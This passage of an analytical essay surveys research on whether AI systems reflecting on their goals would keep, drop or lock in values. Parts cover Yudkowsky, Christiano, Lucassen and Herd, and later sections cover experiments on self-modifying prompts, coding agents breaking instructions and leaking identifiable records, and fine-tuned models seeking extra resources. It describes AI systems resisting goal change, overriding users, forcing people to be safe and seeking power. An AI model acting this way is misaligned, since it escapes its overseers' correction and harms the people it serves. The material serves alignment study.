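Ties are the only source of such differences in the model, because the agent considers every option at every step. A real person takes up arguments one at a time, so their order may matter. Suppose the shopper has the weights in the second row of her table and, before comparing theories, reads a persuasive book defending the humans-only theory. She adjusts her judgements to fit it, giving up her judgement about pigs and her belief in equal treatment. When she then looks for the best theory of her new judgements,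 the humans-only theory fits all of them, so she stops there. If she had compared the theories first, she would have given up pork, even with the same starting beliefs, arguments and weights.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises this problem in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021). Some philosophers hold that a person should value whatever she would value after ideal reflection. Carlsmith objects that there are many ways to idealise a person, that they may lead to different values, and that there may be no fact about which of them is right. The shopper, for example, has at least two ideal selves whose views on pork she could consider.

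She could reply that she should trust whatever all her ideal selves agree on. This gives her an answer, since she keeps her judgement about humans under every set of weights in the table and after reading the book. The approach is more limited between people, though, because Freivogel found no individual sentence that survived from every starting point. Carlsmith's less ambitious response is that she can treat the views of her possible future selves as advice, but has to decide for herself which selves to listen to.

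Reflection might also never finish. A comment on *A couple of quick points about “reflective equilibrium”* suggests that a person's moral judgements could keep shifting between several sets of conclusions as she reviews arguments she has already considered. Beisbart and colleagues' proof rules this out for their agent, but only because the agent's sentences, arguments and weights never change. The proof doesn't cover someone who keeps meeting new arguments, or who cares less about simplicity as she gets older. Logical inductors do settle while new theorems keep arriving, but those theorems come from fixed axioms, and moral reflection has no axioms that everyone accepts.

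Defenders of the method can accept all this. Freivogel reads his results as support for pluralism, the view that several conflicting sets of beliefs can each be justified for the people who hold them. He adds that people who discover they have reached different equilibria should treat this as a reason to think again. His agents couldn't do so because they had no information about one another, and he leaves open whether interaction would make their views converge or polarise.

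Pluralism still leaves each person to choose her weights. Beisbart and colleagues say the weights might be fixed by the method itself, vary with the topic, or be up to the person. They also suggest finding weights that make the model behave as the method's defenders expect. That is a sensible way to test a model of the method, but it would not help the shopper. To pick the weights that gave the most plausible answer about pigs, she would already need to know which answer was most plausible. If she used reflective equilibrium to choose them, she would need another set of weights.

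## AI systems examining their own goals

An AI system that could rewrite its own goals would face a difficulty like the shopper's, because it could judge the new goals only by standards it held before the change. In the Arbital entry *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, Yudkowsky (2016) uses this point to distinguish the faults a self-improving AI would repair from those it would keep.

### Faults that repair themselves

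Suppose an AI wants to make as many paperclips as possible and has a wrong belief about gravity. The belief spoils its plans for mining asteroids, so it ends up with fewer paperclips and has a reason to find the mistake. An AI that wanted staples, or human happiness, would have the same reason. Yudkowsky's own examples of such faults include trouble understanding general relativity, losing to humans at poker, and crashing when shown a picture of a dolphin. He expects them to disappear as a self-improving AI gets better at understanding the world, even if nobody works on them directly.

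Like the AI that wanted titanium cubes, the paperclip AI has no reason to rewrite the goal itself, because it would expect fewer paperclips if its goal changed. An AI that began by wanting staples would keep that goal for the same reason. Yudkowsky gives the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he can foresee that he would then kill them, and he doesn't want that to happen.

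Both goals are reflectively stable, meaning that an agent with either one would keep it even if it could examine and change it. The paperclip AI won't come to see wanting paperclips as a mistake, however much it learns about the world.

Yudkowsky thinks the same may be true of an AI's decision theory (its rule for turning beliefs and goals into choices) and of its prior (the probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence). Suppose two forecasters watch a coin land heads in nine of ten flips. One started with no view about the coin and now gives heads a probability of 83%. The other started out believing the coin was fair, as firmly as if she had already seen 100 heads and 100 tails, and now gives heads 52%. Each expects her own forecast to be more accurate, so neither has a reason to adopt the other's starting point.

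More tosses would bring these two into agreement, but evidence doesn't correct every prior. In a problem known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks an AI for $10 and promises $10 quadrillion in return. If the AI's prior gives the promise a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true, it expects to gain about $10,000, so it pays. Its designers would call this a bug, but the AI would judge it a good trade, and might keep doing so even as it got better at physics or poker.

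This argument covers agents whose goals are already settled. Gandhi has a firm view about killing, so he can use it to judge the pill. The agent with circular fruit preferences has no single ranking for scoring its possible successors, so the argument doesn't predict which one it would choose to become.

### What an AI would count as a flaw

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss agents with conflicting drives in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online material for their book. They expect AIs to eventually become able to change themselves freely, and to fix whatever they then regard as flaws. A person torn between spite and a wish for peace may choose peace as she grows wiser, but she does so because of other things she cares about, which an AI might not share.

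In their example, an AI has one drive that leads it to inflame its users' psychosis and another that leads it to make things up. If these conflicted, the AI would resolve the conflict using its remaining drives, which might be just as strange. They compare this to a serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined, and probably more dangerous as a result.

Reflection could even remove a good drive. An AI that started with something like human curiosity might decide that calculating the value of new information is more efficient, and delete the drive. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even if engineers made some early progress in giving an AI partly humane goals, reflection could erase all of it in an afternoon.

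They are right that reflection alone doesn't produce kindness, as the example of the perfectly coherent bigot showed. But their pessimism also assumes that the drives an AI uses to judge its other drives will be alien. They hold that AIs by default lack all of the human machinery of motivation. That is less obvious for a language model, which learns from human writing and is then trained to be helpful and honest. Its standards for judging its own drives might come from that writing and training.

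### A motive to defer

In a comment on Yudkowsky's entry, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that reflectively stable traits won't fix themselves. He thought designers could either work out the correct settings for these traits and build a system that keeps them, or build a system that is motivated to defer to human judgement, including the judgement people would reach if they thought about the question properly. He found deference much more promising.

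Deferring to people would change what an AI counts as a flaw. Suppose an AI's prior leads it to pay the stranger $10. If it consults only its own goals, it finds nothing to correct. If it instead wants to use whatever prior people would endorse on reflection, it treats its current prior as provisional. Learning that its users think the payment is foolish then gives it a reason to change, just as learning that it was wrong about gravity would. A motive to defer could therefore lead an AI to correct many faults it would otherwise keep.

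Christiano added that designers will need methods for making a system defer to people about values anyway, and that the same methods should work for priors and decision theories. Designers would then have fewer things to get right in advance, but they would rely heavily on the system understanding deference correctly. Suppose a system takes "what my user would endorse" to mean "what I could talk my user into". It could ask its user whether this reading is right, but it would interpret the answer using the same mistaken idea.

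Such a system also has to act before it has finished correcting itself, and a bad prior might do great damage in the meantime. Christiano doubted this, particularly for what he calls act-based agents, which choose actions their user would approve of instead of pursuing a distant goal. He wrote that problems like Pascal's mugging don't seem to arise for them. That is plausible if the user would disapprove of paying the mugger.

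Two further doubts come from outside the exchange. People who reflect may reach different equilibria, so "what humans would endorse on reflection" may not give the system a single answer. Yudkowsky compares deference to believing that 222 + 222 = 555, and would expect a capable system to have trouble keeping a motive to defer at all. That depends on how much deferring conflicts with the system's other aims, and in Christiano's proposal deferring is a large part of what the system wants.

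### Stepping back

James Lucassen, an alignment researcher, has argued that a skill any useful agent needs could cause trouble well before AI systems can rewrite their weights at will, which present language models can't do. He is concerned with systems that behave well only as long as they don't examine their values too closely, a condition he calls unreflective alignment. He thinks most current alignment work aims at this condition, and that it is probably the more promising aim because values that survive any amount of scrutiny are so hard to build.

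Lucassen uses "value-reflection" to mean finding conflicts between one's values and resolving them by refining or giving up one or both values. A chatbot that is supposed to be helpful and harmless faces such a conflict when someone asks it for help making a nuclear bomb. It might conclude that harmlessness sometimes takes priority.

His argument that capable agents will start doing this has four premises.

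1. Long tasks require stepping back, which means abandoning an approach that has stopped looking promising and returning to the higher goal to choose another.
2. An agent that learns to step back in some tasks will do it in others.
3. The skill will eventually reach the agent's own values.
4. Values that nobody designed to survive scrutiny will change under it.

The case for the first premise is partly arithmetic. A plan with ten steps and five options at each has nearly 10 million versions. An agent has to learn when to reconsider its approach, because it can waste all its time on a bad one if it never does, and it makes hardly any progress if it reconsiders everything after each step.

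Suppose a company asks an agent to make its website faster. The agent decides to shrink the images, the program for doing this crashes, and the agent spends three hours trying to find out why. If it steps back, it may realise that images account for very little of the delay and drop the whole approach. People do this constantly, as when they stop feeling along a wall for a light switch and use their phone instead. Lucassen uses the variety of such cases to support the second premise, arguing that an agent will get a lot of practice at stepping back because the skill is useful at every level of almost every task.

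The third premise depends on what exactly the agent learns. Lucassen proposes that the best rule is for the agent to step back if and only if doing so would change what it does next. Otherwise it wastes time either reviewing a plan it will keep or pursuing one it would drop. But by definition, an unreflectively aligned agent would change its priorities a lot if it examined them. So the rule that requires the agent to stop debugging the image program also requires it to re-examine "do what the company asks".

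For the fourth premise, Lucassen imagines giving GPT-4 a thousand cases in which helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty conflict, and making it think until it has a stable set of values. He expected the real GPT-4 mostly to refuse to choose. If it did choose, he thought, the result would depend on the relative strengths of the rules of thumb it uses to recognise help or harm. Those rules may not be much like a person's, so people could find its conclusions very surprising. The shopper's view of pigs similarly depended on how much weight she gave to simplicity.

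Lucassen raises several objections to his own argument. It needs all four premises, and even if each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is only about 41%. The argument also relies on intuitions about how minds must work, which may not carry over to AI. Humans look like a counterexample too, because they can step back well enough to do original research, yet they often spend years on a career or project without asking whether it serves anything they care about.

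A critic answered the last point by arguing that people do leave careers, and that those who don't may stay because their lives are going tolerably well. People usually step back because of failure, the critic said, and they want AI for difficult work that will involve a lot of failure. Lucassen agreed that this significantly weakened the comparison with humans. He had been about to reply that failure in his own research had never made him question whether he should be doing it, but then realised that it had. The critic also rejected Lucassen's reasons for the fourth premise, and thought it more natural to say that the agent's training had failed to carry over to new situations than that the agent was resolving an inner conflict.

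The third premise seems to me the weakest. An agent can't know whether reconsidering its priorities would change them without doing it, so in practice it has to learn which signs suggest that it should, such as a program that keeps crashing. Training can teach it those signs for subgoals, because dropping a bad subgoal earns it more reward. Since dropping the user's goal doesn't earn it more reward, an agent might learn to question its subgoals but not the task itself.

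Lucassen suggests that trainers could teach an agent to notice recent, small mistakes quickly. They could treat the ability to quickly recognize mistakes in the higher levels of its plans as dangerous. An agent trained this way would sometimes get stuck, and someone would have to restart it.

In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) ran preliminary tests on the leading language models of the GPT-4 era. They found that both stepping back of the kind Lucassen describes and unstable preferences increased with scale and capability. The second result is compatible with the evidence that larger models have more coherent preferences, because preferences can fit together at any one time and still be easy to change. These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, since the models tested could do little extended reasoning.

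### An agent that asks why it follows instructions

In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025), Seth Herd applies a similar argument to agents built on language models. Herd imagines "SuperClaude", a future agent that handles long tasks about as well as a focused person, has some long-term memory, and starts out helpful, harmless and honest. A user asks it to evaluate a product, and it sets itself the subgoal of sorting real reviews from fake ones. When it finishes, it asks itself why it was doing that, and traces the subgoal back to evaluating the product and then to the user's request.

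Usually the agent will stop there and hand over its results. But the habit of asking what each goal is for could lead it to ask why it pursues users' goals at all. Herd thinks it would have a reason to ask, because an agent that doesn't know what a goal is for may pursue it badly, and a language model's top-level goal is especially unclear, since it exists only as tendencies that training has left in the weights.

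Herd leaves open what the agent would conclude. It might decide that its goal is to follow instructions, or to be helpful in the way its makers intended. It might decide that "helpfulness" means following whatever suggestions appear earlier in its text, in which case it would not need humans. Or it might decide that preventing harm matters most and that it should force people to be safe. The agent might compare these readings by imagining how each would apply if it ran the world. Its trainers would probably not have tested its values in that situation, so tests of its ordinary behaviour would be weak evidence of what it would conclude.

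The agent's conclusions about its goals could then become harder to change. An agent that wants both paperclips and stamps can't put all its effort into both. Once it realises this, it has a reason to rank its goals and stop its later self from overturning the ranking. Herd compares this to a liquid turning solid. He once hoped the process would lock in an AI's good intentions before it became very capable. He now thinks an agent would want to check which priorities are really its own before fixing them, and this is the examination he worries about. When he discussed the problem with Claude Opus 4.1, the model itself brought up the idea of preventing its future self from reinterpreting its goals.

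That conversation is weak evidence, because a model asked to reason about an agent's goals can easily produce an idea common in writing about AI. Herd's other anecdotes are weak evidence too. In long conversations where GPT-4o claimed to be conscious and to want to survive, for example, the model may have been following the user's lead. In September 2025, Herd knew of no experiment that directly tested what happens when a model reasons about its goals. He pointed out that even the 2024 tests examined only whether models move sensibly from a subgoal to the goal above it.

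### Six models rewriting their own instructions

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) came closer to such a test by letting six language models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. Each model began with an empty prompt. It could write a new version, try it out in conversations with a copy of itself, and then adopt it, discard it, or declare convergence, meaning that no further change would help. Most runs had a limit of 20 versions.

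Stroganov gave each model one of three tasks: make a happier version of itself, make a better version of itself, or do whatever it liked. Each combination of model and task had three runs, for a total of 54. The table shows how many ended with the model declaring convergence.

| Model | No goal | Happier | Better | All nine runs | Drafts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 100% | 72% |
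| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 100% | 68% |
| Grok-4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 67% | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 44% | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 0 | 0 | 22% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 0 | 11% | 4% |

Both Claude models stopped every time, usually after one to three versions. GPT-4o, by far the oldest of the six, stopped in one run out of nine. Stroganov let one of GPT-4o's other runs continue to version 101, and it still hadn't stopped. The output at version 50 described a "remarkable evolution", but the model had kept the same eight sections and mostly swapped adjectives, replacing "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" and "Innovative" with "Pioneering".

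Gemini's attempts to become happier kept leading it back to similar identities. In one run it called itself the Weaver, then decided that a tapestry is dead because it doesn't grow, and became the Gardener. It later found the Gardener burdened by responsibility and became the Resonator, and then the Prism. The Gardener or a similar identity appeared four times in 20 versions. Gemini was good at finding fault with its current self, but it also found fault with each new self, so it never settled on one.

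To check whether the changes were improvements, Stroganov took questions that five of the models had used to test their "better" versions. He had each model answer them under both the old and the new prompt, then asked the same model, using the old prompt, to choose the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced each one. He counted a preference only if the model chose the same answer when the order was swapped.

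| Model | Comparisons | New version better | Old version better | No reliable preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-4o could not reliably distinguish any of its sampled revisions from the previous version, and GPT-5.1 chose the previous version more often than its revision. Most of Opus's successes came from its first prompt, which was compared with having no prompt at all. The models were also poor at judging their own tests. None of their 631 notes about improvements mentioned that a better answer might be due to chance, although a model can answer the same question differently each time.

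A model can therefore declare convergence without having reached a coherent set of goals. The Claude models tested each version more heavily than the other models did and rejected most of their drafts, which suggests that they had a higher standard for making a change. But they may just have been more inclined to stop. Every model was told in its instructions that stopping was acceptable.

The values in the prompts were more alike than the stopping points. For every model, honesty, clarity and curiosity each appeared in the first or last prompt of at least five of its nine runs, and no model adopted a value that favoured deception or seeking power. Stroganov says this common core remained stable through more than 100 revisions. The wording was less stable. In 22 of the 54 runs, a later prompt dropped an earlier one's vocabulary of honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty.

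This evidence is mildly reassuring, but it concerns only stated values. Stroganov measured what the models wrote about themselves and did not test whether a prompt that praised honesty made a model more honest. GPT-4o's long run shows that a model can keep producing new words about its values while its answers stay much the same.

The experiment is also an easy test of reflective stability, because changing a system prompt leaves the weights unchanged. GPT-4o used the same weights to write its first prompt, write its hundredth, and judge every draft in between. The same values would be likely to recur even if the model never examined them, and the shared values were already in the first version. When Stroganov asked five of the models directly about their values, each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to any other model's. This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that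 an AI judges changes to itself by its existing standards, which in this case sounded decent.

### Instructions against values

Praising honesty involved no trade-off for Stroganov's models. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) examined what models do when a value conflicts with an instruction during ordinary work. They gave programming agents a series of 12 tasks and a standing instruction that favoured one value over another. For example, it might tell the agent to send out user records with names attached because this made the data more useful. In some runs, the program contained comments supporting the opposing value, ranging from a colleague's casual suggestion to a notice that auditors had found a serious breach of privacy law.

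The researchers also reversed each conflict, so that the instruction favoured privacy and the comments favoured usefulness. Other experiments set security against convenience and against efficiency. The models tested were GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, with ten runs for each condition.

GPT-5 mini never broke an instruction that favoured usefulness when there were no comments, but it did so almost every time when comments favoured privacy. When the instruction favoured privacy, comments about usefulness had almost no effect. When the instruction put efficiency before security and comments argued for security, GPT-5 mini obeyed at first but disobeyed in every run by the ninth task. Haiku showed the same asymmetry for privacy and convenience but hardly any for efficiency. Grok showed the opposite asymmetry on privacy, and comments led it to send out identifiable records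 that it was supposed to make anonymous.

The models tended to settle conflicts in favour of some values over others, though which values they favoured differed between models. Saebo and colleagues treat this as drift, and they warn that an attacker could control an agent by inventing a security scare. But the comments also contained new information. A human programmer told to export names might reasonably stop too after reading that auditors had called this a critical breach. The imbalance between the two sides is better evidence than the stopping itself that the models gave more weight to privacy and security, but only if the comments for each side were about equally persuasive.

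These agents changed what they did without necessarily changing any goal. They also didn't resolve the conflict in Lucassen's sense, since they had no occasion to revise a general principle.

### What a little reasoning hides

Lucassen's fourth premise implies that a model that thinks before it acts may move away from its trained values. Jerry Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found a case where thinking seemed to move a model back towards them. He trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small reasoning model, on 6,000 medical questions with answers, and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. He then asked them 30 unrelated questions, each in six wordings, about whether they would take more resources, access or influence than their task needed.

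The table shows how many percentage points lower each copy's rate of declining the extra resources was than that of a copy trained only on correct advice. Each column uses the same weights, with reasoning switched on or off.

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |
| Reasoning off | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |

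The copy trained on answers of which three-quarters were harmful looked normal with reasoning on but behaved far worse with it off. In a separate run, Kaplan limited this copy's reasoning to 256 tokens, perhaps 200 words. That was enough to cut the gap from 21 points to 5, even though the limit usually stopped the model before it had finished.

Kaplan found that the model's reasoning was acceptable about as often as its answers, so it doesn't seem to have been planning something selfish and then hiding it. One explanation he offers is that reasoning allows the model's original safety training to affect its behavior again. That would be a kind of self-correction, in which an older disposition overrides a newer one.

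Another possible explanation doesn't involve the model noticing any conflict. The medical examples contained no reasoning, so the training may mainly have changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason. Consistent with this, the gap fell from 23 points to about 15 when Kaplan replaced the reasoning with rows of dots or a repeated sentence, filler that includes no weighing of values. The effect of the filler is uncertain, because the differences in most of the individual comparisons could be due to chance. The model's own reasoning reduced the gap to 5 points in the same experiment, so its content probably mattered as well.

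Either way, the harmful disposition remained in the weights. It reappeared whenever Kaplan switched the reasoning off, and when the harmful share reached 90%, it appeared even with reasoning on. These results count only slightly against Lucassen's premise, because they come from one small model that reasoned about the questions rather than about its own goals.

### From reasoning to reply

A model may also reason about a value and then not act on it. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) collected 4,941 situations in which someone asks for advice. For each one, they asked a model whether its advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on ten broad values, such as security, achievement and tradition. In separate tests, the model answered the person either directly or after four steps of reasoning. Another language model then judged which values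 each reply supported.

The next table shows how well the replies matched the models' stated values, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random labels would score about 0.30.

| Model | Direct reply | Reply after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |

Reasoning before replying made the match slightly worse in three of the four models. GPT-4o often mentioned power, achievement or the person's wish for excitement in its reasoning, then left them out of its reply. It was more likely to keep security in the reply. Rakshit and colleagues suggest that later training may teach models to prefer socially acceptable replies, even when they can recognise other considerations.

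The score counts an endorsed value as a mismatch if the reply doesn't mention it, but leaving out a value isn't always a failure. Someone advising a friend about a risky job might consider the excitement and then decide that the rent matters more. A short reply also can't express ten values. Still, if reasoning brought a model's conduct into line with its values, we would expect the scores to rise, and only Gemini's did.

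Rakshit and colleagues also tried to repair the mismatch with a group of programs that compared GPT-4o's text with its stated values and rewrote the text. Two rounds of rewriting raised the score only from 0.432 to 0.444 when the programs changed the reasoning, but from 0.451 to 0.577 when they changed a direct reply. The programs detected values with the same method as the final scoring, which probably inflated the 0.577 figure. In blind comparisons where people had a preference, they also chose the rewritten reply 65% of the time, compared with 60% when the programs had corrected only the reasoning.
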